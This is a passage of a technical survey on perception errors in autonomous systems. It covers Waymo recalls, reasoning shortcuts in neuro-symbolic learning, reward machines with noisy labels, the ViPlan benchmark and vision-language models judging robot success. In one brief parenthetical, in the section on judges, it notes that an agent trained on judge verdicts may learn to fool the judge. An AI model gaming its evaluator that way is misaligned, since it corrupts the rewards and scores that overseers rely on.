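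NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists six perception faults in Phoenix in April 2026, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove into construction zones. In May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes near San Francisco by driving between the cones. Waymo attributed those events to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so its filing doesn't separate the two causes.

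The school bus recall involved both the cars' predictions and the priorities among their rules. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or were stopping for such a bus and then drove on. The cars had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, such as school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do, and after that the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus was in the way, so the car moved. The rule was older and had not caused this behaviour before, which suggests that the new prediction method was at fault. But Waymo's stated remedy changes the priorities, so that a car stays stopped for a bus with flashing lights even when the software wrongly predicts that the car is in the way.

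Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault, and updated its 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents and said five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The NTSB is also investigating an incident with an Austin school bus on 12 January, after Waymo had finished the rollout. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

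Waymo's remedy for construction zones improves recognition and also makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. The car slows before it is certain, and can still stop when it gets a clearer view. On the flooded road, the car also slowed for water it might not be able to cross, but there this response was the defect, because a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control.

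## Logical rules over learned concepts: correct answers from wrong meanings

In Tempe, Uber's software misclassified a pedestrian and the car failed to brake in time, so investigators could trace the failure to the wrong predicate. But software can get a predicate wrong and still choose the right action every time. Researchers have found many examples in neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network supplies the truth values of predicates and a fixed logical rule computes an answer from them.

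Designers usually train such a system on the final answers alone, because labelling every picture with every predicate is expensive. A driving system, for example, trains on dashcam pictures marked "stop" or "go", and nobody tells the network which pictures contain a red light. One of its outputs is called red_light only because the rule uses that name. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies reasoning shortcuts, in which a system fits the training answers as well as any system could, but its predicates (which the paper calls concepts) don't have the intended meanings.

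### Swapping red lights and pedestrians

The main example is the rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network could swap the two, reporting a red light when there is a pedestrian and a pedestrian when there is a red light.

| Red light in the picture | Pedestrian in the picture | Network's red_light | Network's pedestrian | Correct answer | Answer from the network's values |
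|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | false | false | go | go |
| yes | no | false | true | stop | stop |
| no | yes | true | false | stop | stop |
| yes | yes | true | true | stop | stop |

The last two columns are identical, so more pictures of the same kind would not help. Having the network output probabilities does not help either. DeepProbLog, one of the systems Marconato and colleagues tested, computes the probability of an answer by adding up the probabilities of all the combinations for which the rule gives that answer. If the network assigns 0.9 to red_light and 0.2 to pedestrian, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two values also gives 0.92, so training does not favor either assignment.

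The swap causes harm when engineers reuse the network with a different rule, for example in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

| In the picture during an emergency | Correct answer | Answer from the swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go |
| red light only | go | stop |
| pedestrian only | stop | go |
| both | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty junction and drives at a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light.

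The same can happen to a goal condition. Suppose a robot's goal is that the cup be on the shelf and the gripper be empty, and the network learns both predicates from pictures marked only "done" or "not done". The network can swap the two predicates and still classify every training picture correctly. If the cup is on the table and the gripper is empty, the swapped network reports that the cup is on the shelf and the gripper is full. The robot correctly treats the whole goal as unmet, but it opens its empty gripper instead of fetching the cup. If someone then gives it only the goal of having the cup on the shelf, it treats that goal as achieved before it has moved.

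Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe shortcuts as failures of symbol grounding and list other consequences. A car whose network has swapped pedestrians and red lights will stop for a pedestrian but give a red light as its reason. A proof that this car always stops for pedestrians is a proof about the network's pedestrian output, which responds to red lights. They also note that a shortcut is harmless if the only aim is to get correct answers under the same rule and in the same conditions.

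### Counting the shortcuts

Shortcuts are possible when the rule gives the same answer for more than one combination of predicate values. The stop rule gives "stop" for three combinations, so you can't tell from the answer which of them was in the picture.

To count shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues describe a network by a function α. For each true combination g, α(g) is the combination that the network reports. If β is the rule, the network answers every training example correctly when

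β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The count is the number of functions α that pass this test. One is the correct reading, α(g) = g, and the others are shortcuts. The count assumes that a picture determines which predicates are true and that the predicates determine the answer. It covers only networks that always output the same combination for the same g.

If the training data include every combination and the network can learn any α, then n combinations that lead to the same answer can be reported in nⁿ ways, because the network can report any of the n for each of them. The total is the product of these counts over all answers. For the stop rule this is 3³ × 1¹ = 27, and one of these is the intended meaning, which leaves 26 shortcuts. The swap is one shortcut, and another is to report a red light, and never a pedestrian, whenever either is present.

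The number of ways a network can answer correctly depends on its training data and design. In one of Marconato and colleagues' tests, the system receives two pictures of handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. The three training pairs are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. If the network processes both pictures together, it can output any pair of digits with the right sum. There are two such pairs for a sum of 1, three for 2 and five for 4, so the network can label the training pairs in 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 ways and still get every sum right.

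If the network reads each digit separately, it must read a 0 the same way in both pairs that contain one. If aᵢ is its reading of the digit i, then a₀ + a₁ = 1, a₀ + a₂ = 2 and a₁ + a₃ = 4. The first equation allows only 0 or 1 for a₀, and each choice determines the other three readings.

| Digit in the picture | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

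The shortcut misreads all four digits, but its sums are still right: 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. Training the system on products as well rules out this shortcut, because 0 × 2 is 0 but the shortcut gives 1 × 1 = 1. Products alone would not be enough either, because the 2 appears only in a product with 0, so the network could read it as any digit.

This shortcut reads both 0 and 2 as 1, so it isn't a swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints and gives an example in which 1 and 2 can be swapped. But a designer who checked only for such swaps would miss the shortcut in the table. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that ruling out swaps of two values is necessary but not sufficient to prevent shortcuts.

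Even complete data may leave shortcuts. Suppose the answer is whether two bits differ, and the training data contain all four pairs of bits. Two pairs lead to each answer, so 2² × 2² = 16 ways of reading the pairs give correct answers throughout. Reading each bit separately with the same network leaves two, the correct one and one that takes every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. If the question is instead whether the sum of three bits is odd, reading each bit separately with the same network removes the last shortcut, because flipping all three bits changes the answer.

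### How often networks learn them

Counting the wrong solutions doesn't show whether training will end in one. Marconato and colleagues tested this with three kinds of system: DeepProbLog; the semantic loss, which penalises a network for predicates that don't fit the answer; and logic tensor networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. They trained each kind on all 100 pairs of digits and kept 30 runs of each that fitted the answers almost perfectly. Between 83% and 100% of the runs had learned a shortcut when the network read both digits together, but none had when it read each digit separately. Reading the digits separately leaves only one solution because the data include every pair of equal digits, and each of those pairs has a different sum.

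A harder test, MNIST-EvenOdd, contains only 16 of the 100 pairs and never mixes even digits with odd ones. Here shortcuts exist even when the network reads each digit separately. Marconato and colleagues count 7 × 7 = 49 solutions, but solving their equations for digits from 0 to 9 gives 6 × 6 = 36, though the argument holds either way.

The F1 score combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect classifier. The three systems had F1 scores of 85, 99 and 98 for the sums, and between 0.1 and 0.3 for the digits. Guessing the digits at random would have scored about 10. A shortcut can score lower than that because it makes the same mistake every time.

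| Training on MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog, digit score | Semantic loss, digit score | Logic tensor networks, digit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| sums only | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| with labels for the digits 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| with a penalty for using some digits more than others | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| with both | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

Labels for 4 and 9 are sufficient in theory, because fixing those two readings determines all the others, but they helped little on their own in practice. The count covers only networks that fit the whole training objective perfectly, and real training can stop at a solution that fits the sums well and the labels badly.

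The fourth test used dashcam pictures with 21 predicates and four actions, such as stopping and turning left. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 for the actions and 39.4 for the predicates. By the formula, this task has about 10⁹⁰³ solutions when the network reads the predicates together. Shortcuts explain only part of the low predicate score. A network that learned the predicates entirely from human labels scored only 60.3, partly because the labels for left turns were poor.

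### Remedies and their costs

The formulas also show how much each remedy would narrow the choice for the stop rule. The figures below assume that the network can learn any α and that pictures of all four situations are available.

| Training for the stop rule | Solutions left | Shortcuts left |
|---|---|---|
| "stop" and "go" only | 27 | 26 |
| network must also keep enough information to redraw the picture | 6 | 5 |
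| full labels for pictures with only a pedestrian | 9 | 8 |
| full labels for all three "stop" situations | 1 | 0 |
| the emergency rule as a second task | 4 | 3 |

Requiring the network to redraw the picture prevents it from giving the same combination for two different situations, but it doesn't rule out a swap, which keeps them distinct. The second task rules out the swap. Its three remaining shortcuts can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present, and both rules make the vehicle stop in that case anyway.

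The most direct remedy is to label the predicates, which people have to do. On the dashcam pictures, these labels raised DeepProbLog's predicate score from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action score fell from 71.4 to 68.2. A company that judged the system only by its actions would therefore choose the version with the worse predicates.

A few labels may be enough if the method uses them well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that its method raised DeepProbLog's digit score on MNIST-EvenOdd from 4% to 96% with a single labelled example per concept. On a second synthetic benchmark, the concept score rose from 25% to 94%. Part of the analysis assumes that pictures of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation. That is plausible for handwritten digits but less certain for traffic scenes, where "obstacle" can mean a van or a fallen branch.

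Training on several tasks needs no labels for the predicates. With the three digit pairs described above, systems trained only on sums scored 0.0 on the digits, while those trained on both sums and products scored between 98 and 100. But developers must find a second task that depends on the same predicates in a different way and collect answers for it, which may be scarce. A car company, for example, has few pictures in which an ambulance correctly ignored a red light.

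Reading the predicates separately is easy when each one has its own picture, as the digits do. In a dashcam picture, the network would first need to know which part shows the traffic light, and that is much of what it is supposed to learn.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) leaves the shortcuts in place and instead lowers the system's confidence in the predicates they affect. It trains several networks to differ from one another, so that they disagree on those predicates. For a picture of a pedestrian, one network might output "pedestrian" and another "red light". Both lead to "stop", so the system stays certain of the answer, while its confidence in each predicate drops to about a half.

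A standard system can't represent this doubt. DeepProbLog gives each predicate an independent probability, so two values of 0.5 would make "stop" only 75% likely. It can be certain of "stop" only if it is certain of at least one predicate, so training pushes it towards confidence in one reading, whether or not that reading is right.

Flagging requires training several networks, and it doesn't correct anything. A robot like Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's PR2 would respond to low confidence by looking again. That wouldn't resolve this kind of doubt, because the networks would give conflicting answers about the second picture too, and somebody would still have to tell the system what a pedestrian is.

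### Reward machines with unreliable labels

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A reward machine is a small automaton that gives the reward when predicates become true in a given order. Each transition between its states has a logical condition and a numerical reward. After each of the agent's steps, a labelling function determines which predicates hold, and the machine takes the transition whose condition they satisfy.

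Suppose a hospital robot has to collect a blood sample and then take it to the laboratory. The reward machine starts in state A and moves to state B when "has sample" becomes true. In state B, it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task when "in laboratory" becomes true. It needs state B so that it rewards arrival at the laboratory only after the robot has collected the sample. A single false "has sample" label can make it reward the robot for arriving without a sample.

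| Step | What happens | Labels reported | State afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robot leaves its charger | none | A | 0 |
| 2 | robot passes an empty tray | has sample (wrong) | B | 0 |
| 3 | robot drives down the corridor | none | B | 0 |
| 4 | robot enters the laboratory without a sample | in laboratory | end | 1 |

The labels are correct again at step 3, but the machine has no transition back to A. GOAL agents have the same problem when one false percept deletes a goal. If the labelling function instead misses the robot picking up the sample, the machine may stay in A and give no reward for a completed delivery.

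Li, Chen and Vaezipoor (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, treated this as a problem of hidden information, because an agent that is uncertain which predicates hold is also uncertain which state the machine is in. Their methods predict the machine's state without first deciding whether each predicate is true. They compared these with existing methods in simple domains and in larger ones that the agent could see only partly, and varied how uncertain the predicates were. They report that their approach worked well and that the experiments showed the limits of the existing methods.

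The group continued this work in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), which warns against combining labels from successive steps as if their errors were independent. Labels from the same ambiguous view can share an error, as the PR2's repeated looks from one spot could, and an agent that combines them this way becomes too confident. A network that predicts the reward machine's state from the whole history can learn that repeated views add no information, provided that its training includes such histories with the correct state.

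Li's group also considered using GPT-4o, which accepts images, as a labelling function. Later researchers have similarly used vision-language models to judge whether a planner's predicates are true.

In these studies, people wrote the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the machine from noisy labels. It searches for logical rules that explain as many of the recorded histories as possible and favours those with little uncertainty, while the agent continues learning how to act. Parac reports that it performed about as well as methods given a handwritten machine, and better than recurrent neural networks, which must learn what to remember from the past.

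### Wrong meanings and wrong readings

Repeated independent readings reduce noise, which is an occasional misreading of a predicate that has the right meaning. They don't correct a shortcut, in which the network consistently applies a wrong meaning. For example, a network that has swapped pedestrians and red lights makes the same mistake on every reading.

Noise in the predicates also causes wrong answers. A network that independently gets each of the two predicates wrong 10% of the time will answer "go" to 9% of the pictures that show only a pedestrian, and its designers will see those errors in the test results. The swapped network makes no errors on the same test, although it misreports both predicates in every one of these pictures.

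Methods that cope well with noise may therefore fail to correct a shortcut. If the hospital robot's labelling function had consistently swapped "has sample" and "in laboratory", a method that learns the machine from the labels could learn a machine with the same two conditions swapped. The robot would still deliver its samples and earn its rewards. The error would show only when someone wrote a new goal using the predicates' names, or compared the labels with pictures that a person had checked.

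## Planning with predicates read by vision-language models: the ViPlan benchmark

A network that learns its predicates only from final answers may learn the wrong meanings, as the systems that swapped red lights and pedestrians did. Vision-language models (VLMs) don't need that training because they have already been trained on large collections of pictures and text. A robot's designer can ask one in English whether the cup is on the shelf and use the answer as the predicate's truth value. A classical planner, descended from Shakey's STRIPS, then chooses the robot's actions.

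Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025) built the *ViPlan* benchmark, which they have since revised, to compare this arrangement with direct planning, in which the VLM looks at the picture and chooses the actions itself. An earlier comparison had favoured the classical planner by a wide margin, but in that comparison only the planner could replan when something went wrong. In ViPlan, both methods can react after every action.

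### One cycle of reading and planning

In the method that Merler and colleagues call VLM-as-grounder, a person writes the goal and the action descriptions in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. Software uses a template to turn each predicate into a question, so holding(bowl) becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?" At the start, it sends the VLM all these questions with a picture of the scene. The answers form the initial list of facts, from which the Fast Downward planner computes a plan.

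Suppose the goal is to have a cup on a shelf, and the cup is on a table within the robot's reach. With the benchmark's household actions, the robot has to grasp the cup, go to the shelf and place the cup on it. The VLM answers questions before and after each action. These are the main ones for grasping and placing.

| Moment | Question | Answer the plan requires |
|---|---|---|
| before grasping | Is the cup within reach? | yes |
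| before grasping | Is the robot holding anything? | no |
| after grasping | Is the robot holding the cup? | yes |
| after grasping | Is the cup on the table? | no |
| before placing | Is the robot holding the cup? | yes |
| before placing | Is the shelf within reach? | yes |
| after placing | Is the cup on the shelf? | yes |
| after placing | Is the robot holding the cup? | no |

If an answer contradicts the plan, the software discards its whole list of facts, because a failed action may have changed something else. A gripper that misses the cup might knock over a bowl. The VLM then answers all the questions again, and Fast Downward makes a new plan from these answers. Shakey's PLANEX instead kept its list of facts and searched for the latest stage of the old plan whose conditions still held.

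The cycle includes no separate question about whether the whole goal has been achieved. A goal fact counts as achieved once the VLM reports it, either at the start or as the effect of an action. The VLM checks it again only if a later action involves it or a contradiction triggers a new reading.

### Two domains with opposite results

The benchmark has a Blocksworld domain and a household domain, each with 25 tasks at each of three difficulty levels, 150 in all. In Blocksworld, coloured blocks stand in columns, and the only action moves the top block of one column to another. The picture shows everything the planner needs. The household tasks, such as sorting books or locking windows, run in the iGibson 2.0 simulator, and the robot sees only part of its surroundings. The software therefore queries the VLM only about what is in view, and the simulator supplies most of the remaining facts.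 When the VLM plans directly, it gets equivalent information as text.

Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models with one version of each method and kept the five that scored best overall. They then ran eight versions, four of each method, on those five. They warn that the scores may be too high because they chose the models using the benchmark's own tasks. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

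| | Blocksworld: simple | medium | hard | Household: simple | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM reads predicates, classical planner plans | 67 | 47 | 24 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| VLM plans directly | 22 | 6 | 1 | 58 | 27 | 18 |

Across all levels, using the models to read predicates for a planner scored 46% in Blocksworld, against 9% for having them plan directly. In the household domain it scored 5%, against 34% for direct planning. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering gave no consistent benefit.

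Merler and colleagues attribute the reversal to a difference between the domains. Blocksworld requires knowing exactly where every block is, and the better models read most of its predicates almost perfectly. In the household domain, a model can often guess a sensible plan from general knowledge. To test this, they gave one of the five models, InternVL3.5 38B, a blank image instead of the picture. Planning directly, it still solved 24% of the household tasks, the same as with the picture, but its Blocksworld score fell from 16% to 4%. When it read predicates for the planner from the blank image, it solved nothing in either domain. The household score for direct planning is therefore poor evidence that the model sees what is in the room.

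The household predicates are also harder to read. Even the strongest models were below 90% accuracy on nextto, open and reachable. This is partly because the simulator has a fixed rule for whether an object is within the robot's reach, while the VLM gets only the question and the picture, which don't specify the limit. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the VLM and the simulator define the predicate differently.

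### How small error rates add up

An episode can require up to 120 correct readings. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy would get all 120 right about 30% of the time, and a model with 99.9% accuracy would do so about 89% of the time. To get all 120 right in 90% of episodes, a model could make only about one mistake per 1,100 readings. At 70% accuracy, which is typical of the five models in the household domain, a model would get ten readings all right only 3% of the time.

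The hard Blocksworld tasks allow a comparison with what happened.

| Model | Accuracy per reading | Chance of 120 independent readings without error | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 38B | 98% | 9% | 60% |
| InternVL3 78B | 98% | 9% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 96% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.02% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 88% | about 0 | 0% |

By this calculation, a few points of accuracy separate a useful system from a useless one. But the two best models did much better than 9%, so it must be too pessimistic to assume that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the task fail.

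Some errors do no harm, such as those about which columns are to the left or right of others, because no action depends on these facts. With six blocks and four columns, these left-right facts make up 24 of the 84 that the VLM reads at the start (leaving out pairs of an object with itself). The cycle can also repair an error, because a later contradiction triggers a fresh reading.

Errors also cluster. Suppose a model makes 1.2 errors per episode on average, which is 1% of 120 readings, but they all fall in one episode out of ten, where an awkward picture causes twelve. Then 90% of episodes contain no error, compared with 30% if errors were independent. However, the errors in the bad episode tend to persist, because Merler and colleagues set the models to answer deterministically, so the same question about the same picture gets the same answer each time. They also tried giving the VLM its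 earlier answers and a notice that something had gone wrong, but this barely helped. Success stayed at 47% in Blocksworld and rose from 4% to 5% in the household domain.

Plain accuracy can also overstate a model's ability. Most facts on such a list are false, since a block is in only one column and rests on at most one other block. In a hard Blocksworld task, a model that always answered "no" would be right on at least 43 of the 54 questions about columns and stacking, or 80%. DeepSeek-VL2 tended to answer "no" to everything, and it solved no Blocksworld tasks at any level despite an accuracy of about 90%. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on true cases and its accuracy on false cases, is 0.5 for a model that always answers "no", the same as for guessing.

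### Errors in preconditions and errors in goals

Merler and colleagues inspected several failed episodes by hand and found that most of the problems came from misread preconditions. If the VLM misclassifies a met precondition as unmet, the planner rules out an action it needs. In one Blocksworld episode, the VLM misclassified the orange block as not being on top of its column, and the planner could find no plan. If the VLM misclassifies an unmet precondition as met, the robot attempts an impossible action, the simulator rejects it, and the robot may repeat the attempt indefinitely.

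In both cases the robot fails to reach the goal and doesn't report success. These episodes are therefore weak evidence about false completion, but good evidence that a correct goal and a sound planner are not enough when perception is unreliable. A lander shuts down its engines if its software wrongly detects a touchdown, whereas a planner's failure to find a plan at least shows that something is wrong.

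The distinction between preconditions and goals is not sharp, however, because the same predicates serve as both. In one household episode, the goal was to have two windows open. One was already open, but the VLM answered that it was closed, and the robot kept trying to open it. The VLM misread a precondition, since a window must be closed before the robot can open it, and also missed that half the goal was complete. In Blocksworld, the predicate clear, which means that nothing is on top of a block, appears in the precondition of every move and in the benchmark's sample goal. It was the hardest Blocksworld predicate to read, and some models did little better than guessing on it.

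Misread preconditions are also easier to find. The simulator rejects an impossible action and reports the failure to the robot. A real robot might push against the open window and damage it, but it would usually get some sign that the action had failed. But if the VLM wrongly confirms the last effect of the last action, no later action can expose the mistake. Merler and colleagues don't count such cases, and they chose the episodes they inspected to explain why tasks failed.

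### When the model also writes the goal

People write the goal formula in ViPlan, whereas *UniPlan* (Ye, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) has a VLM write it from a natural-language instruction such as "Place the mango into the fridge." The system plans for a mobile robot in a large indoor space, using a map with stored photographs of the furniture. The VLM looks at the relevant photographs and lists the objects, their states and the goal. Ordinary software adds the robot's state and the map, and Fast Downward computes the plan.

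With GPT-5.2 as the VLM, the system succeeded in about 84% of runs on 50 tasks, each attempted four times in four settings. Ye and colleagues report the main causes of failure as shares of all runs.

| Cause | Share of all runs | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| VLM found the objects but got their states wrong | 7.49% | 46% |
| VLM missed an object or misjudged a relation between objects | 3.69% | 23% |
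| system didn't retrieve all the relevant places on the map | 3.06% | 19% |
| system misunderstood the instruction | 2.03% | 12% |

The top two rows both concern wrong facts about the scene, and together they make up 69% of the failures. The planner again typically found no plan, because it treats a necessary fact as false if the VLM leaves it off the list. Misunderstood instructions, the closest thing here to a wrong goal, caused about one failure in eight.

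Ye and colleagues assumed that every action works perfectly, and a program with access to the true state decided whether the robot had reached the goal. The robot never had to look at the result of its work, so these figures don't measure how often it would stop too early.

Their other tests support reducing what the VLM has to read or write. When the VLM had to write the whole planning problem, including the map layout, success fell to about 65% without closed doors and 31% with them. Replacing the photographs with text descriptions lowered the average from 84% to 72.5%, since a description written in advance may leave out details such as whether a bowl is empty.

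A VLM can also get a goal wrong when translating it from text, with no picture involved. In *SYMBOLIZER*, Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) had VLMs translate instructions such as "Move all disks to the rightmost peg" into lists of facts for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheap Google model, read the puzzle's starting position from photographs with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.59 on the goals and solved 20% of the puzzles. Better cameras would not have helped, because the agent was pursuing the wrong goal formula.

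### Why the true state belongs in the comparison

A low success rate can come from perception errors, but also from an impossible task, wrong action descriptions, or a planner that runs out of time. Researchers can separate perception errors from the other causes by running the same planner with an oracle, which supplies the true facts from the simulator. Any failures that remain have a cause other than perception.

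Merler and colleagues ran such a check on the household tasks. They gave an oracle planner the complete state from the simulator and confirmed that every task could be solved. The 5% success rate therefore comes from the VLM's readings and the way the cycle responds to them, not from impossible tasks or a defective set of actions. The check is slightly weaker than a full comparison because the simulator places objects at random within allowed regions and actions occasionally fail, so the oracle would not necessarily solve a given task every time.

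In other experiments, the true state helped less than one would expect. In *SkillWrapper*, Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025) tested several systems in a simulated kitchen. One received the simulator's own predicates with their true values and had to learn only when each of its skills works and what it changes. It solved 79% of the easy problems but 22% of the hard ones. The proposed system, in which GPT-5 read its predicates from pictures, solved 74% and 40%. The comparison shows that a system with perfect readings can fail even more often when its predicates or learned action descriptions don't suit the task. The proposed system's 60% failure rate on hard problems therefore does not by itself show that GPT-5 misread the pictures.

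The two baselines measure different things because the kitchen system had to learn its action descriptions, while people wrote them for ViPlan. Giving OGAMUS, the agent that explored simulated rooms, the true objects from the simulator removed only some of its failures, so it is an intermediate case between the two.

### Predicates that a model invents

SkillWrapper leaves more of the predicates' meaning to the model than the other systems do. The robot starts with a set of skills, such as picking up or stacking, and no predicates. It tries sequences of skills and records a picture before and after each attempt. If two attempts at the same skill should both work according to its current predicates, but only one does, the software shows GPT-5 the two cases and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. It does the same when the current predicates don't distinguish the effects of a success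 from those of a failure.

An invented predicate consists of an English label and the types of object it applies to. The software checks whether the predicate holds by querying GPT-5 about a picture, using the label. GPT-5 therefore both generates the label and determines when it applies.

No simulator has an entry for such a predicate, so GPT-5's answer cannot be compared with a stored one. A person can judge from the pictures whether the label fits, but two people may disagree about a vague label. Yang and colleagues' software instead adds the predicate provisionally, works out new descriptions of the skills, and keeps the predicate if these descriptions predict the recorded successes and failures well enough. The system can therefore tolerate occasional misreadings.

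It also means that the software selects predicates for being useful, so it could keep one with a wrong label as long as GPT-5's answers separate the attempts that worked from those that failed. This resembles the reasoning shortcuts of neuro-symbolic systems, though a model already trained on English is less likely to confuse a full cup with a held one than a network trained from scratch. The risk matters most when a person later reads the label and uses it to write a goal.

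Yang and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned descriptions come to match what the skills do. They assume, among other things, that GPT-5 labels the pictures correctly, but acknowledge that real labels are inevitably noisy.

The evaluation also included impossible goals, for which the right response is to find no plan. SkillWrapper recognised all of them in the simulated kitchen and 67% on a real robot arm. A system can score perfectly on this test and still plan poorly. A version that explored at random also got 100% in simulation, but it solved only 4% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones.

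### Whether newer models read better

SYMBOLIZER reports much higher scores on ViPlan than the original study, but it changes the method as well as the model. The VLM lists the objects and then the facts that hold, rather than answering a separate question about each possible fact. The software restricts the VLM's output so that the facts can only name objects already listed. The planner then searches using a simulator that computes the result of each action, so nobody has to write action descriptions.

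Azirar and colleagues also ran ViPlan's own methods with the model they used, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the methods can be compared on the same model. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Tasks | SYMBOLIZER | ViPlan's method, VLM reads predicates | ViPlan's method, VLM plans directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, simple | 100 | 80 | 96 |
| Blocksworld, medium | 100 | 20 | 92 |
| Blocksworld, hard | 76 | 0 | 44 |
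| Household, simple | 92 | 44 | 8 |
| Household, medium | 88 | 48 | 0 |
| Household, hard | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the method while keeping the same model raised the scores greatly, so the gain isn't mainly evidence of better visual perception. In Blocksworld, this newer model did worse at ViPlan's question-answering than InternVL3.5 38B, which solved 100%, 88% and 60% of the tasks at the three levels. The household rows don't measure vision, because SYMBOLIZER received the states there as text.

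The table also reverses ViPlan's main result. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, direct planning does better in Blocksworld and reading predicates does better in the household domain. Azirar and colleagues attribute the lower scores in their reruns to using a cheap model, but that doesn't explain why its direct planning in Blocksworld was so good. Which method does better in a given domain may therefore depend on the model more than ViPlan's averages suggest.

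A better way to test newer models is to keep SYMBOLIZER's method and change the VLM. In a simulated blocks world with three-dimensional graphics, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 for predicates and Mistral Small, an open model from March 2025, scored 0.88. A planner succeeded 100% of the time with Gemini's output and 36% of the time with Mistral's. Both models got the same predicate scores on photographs of real blocks. Azirar and colleagues conclude that current VLMs already excel at reading scenes and mainly lacked systematic search. Ye and colleagues, whose robot worked from photographs of real rooms, conclude nearly the opposite, that future work should concentrate on estimating the state of the scene from images.

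Differences between the scenes explain much of the disagreement. Blocks are large and distinctly coloured, and each is either on top of another or not. In simulated kitchens, which have smaller objects and a wider range of predicates, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.85, Mistral Small 0.75 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.70.

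## Vision-language models as judges of whether a robot has finished its task

ViPlan uses a vision-language model to check one predicate at a time, such as whether the robot is holding the cup. Robotics laboratories also use these models to judge whether a robot's whole attempt succeeded, based on the instruction and a recording of the attempt. Without a goal formula, the model has to determine what the instruction requires as well as whether the recording shows it.

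Laboratories want such a judge because one experiment can produce thousands of attempts, more than people have time to watch. If a robot learns by trial and error, the verdict can be its reward. If it learns from examples, the verdict can decide which recordings to keep. Researchers also rank control programs by these verdicts, and a robot can use one to decide whether to stop or try again. A false verdict of success therefore rewards a failure, adds it to the examples, inflates a score or ends a job too early. (An agent that trains on the verdicts may also learn to fool the judge, which is a separate problem from the judge's ordinary errors.)

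### Thirteen judges and fourteen sources

Developers usually test a judge on recordings from a single source, often their own. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) instead contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, with each source's own labels for success and failure. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally while a robot or its human operator was trying to do the task. People staged most of the others or created them afterwards by altering recordings.

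The 13 judges tested were six general-purpose models, two models trained for general robot work, and five built to detect robot failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of them. The average excludes one data source that contains only failures.

| Judge | Type | Average over 13 sources | Contact-heavy assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general-purpose | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | general-purpose | 0.75 | 0.58 |
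| GPT-4o | general-purpose | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general-purpose, smallest | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The best judge scored 0.76 overall, misjudging about one attempt in four. Its score varied widely by source, from 0.60 on two of them to 0.90 on another. A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, at about three times the cost.

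### Why contact is harder to see than movement

The assembly recordings show people steering a robot arm through precise jobs such as aligning, twisting and pushing parts on a standard test board. No judge scored above 0.60 on these recordings in the main test, although reruns with other settings reached up to 0.65. With only 124 recordings, even 0.60 is hard to distinguish from guessing.

When a robot moves a cup from a table into a box, a large area of the image changes, and the change is visible from almost any camera position. Contact changes the image much less. A peg that has gone all the way into its hole looks nearly the same as one that has stopped just short, and the gripper often hides the spot. A cup that the gripper is holding can also look like one standing between its open fingers, because a camera doesn't record force.

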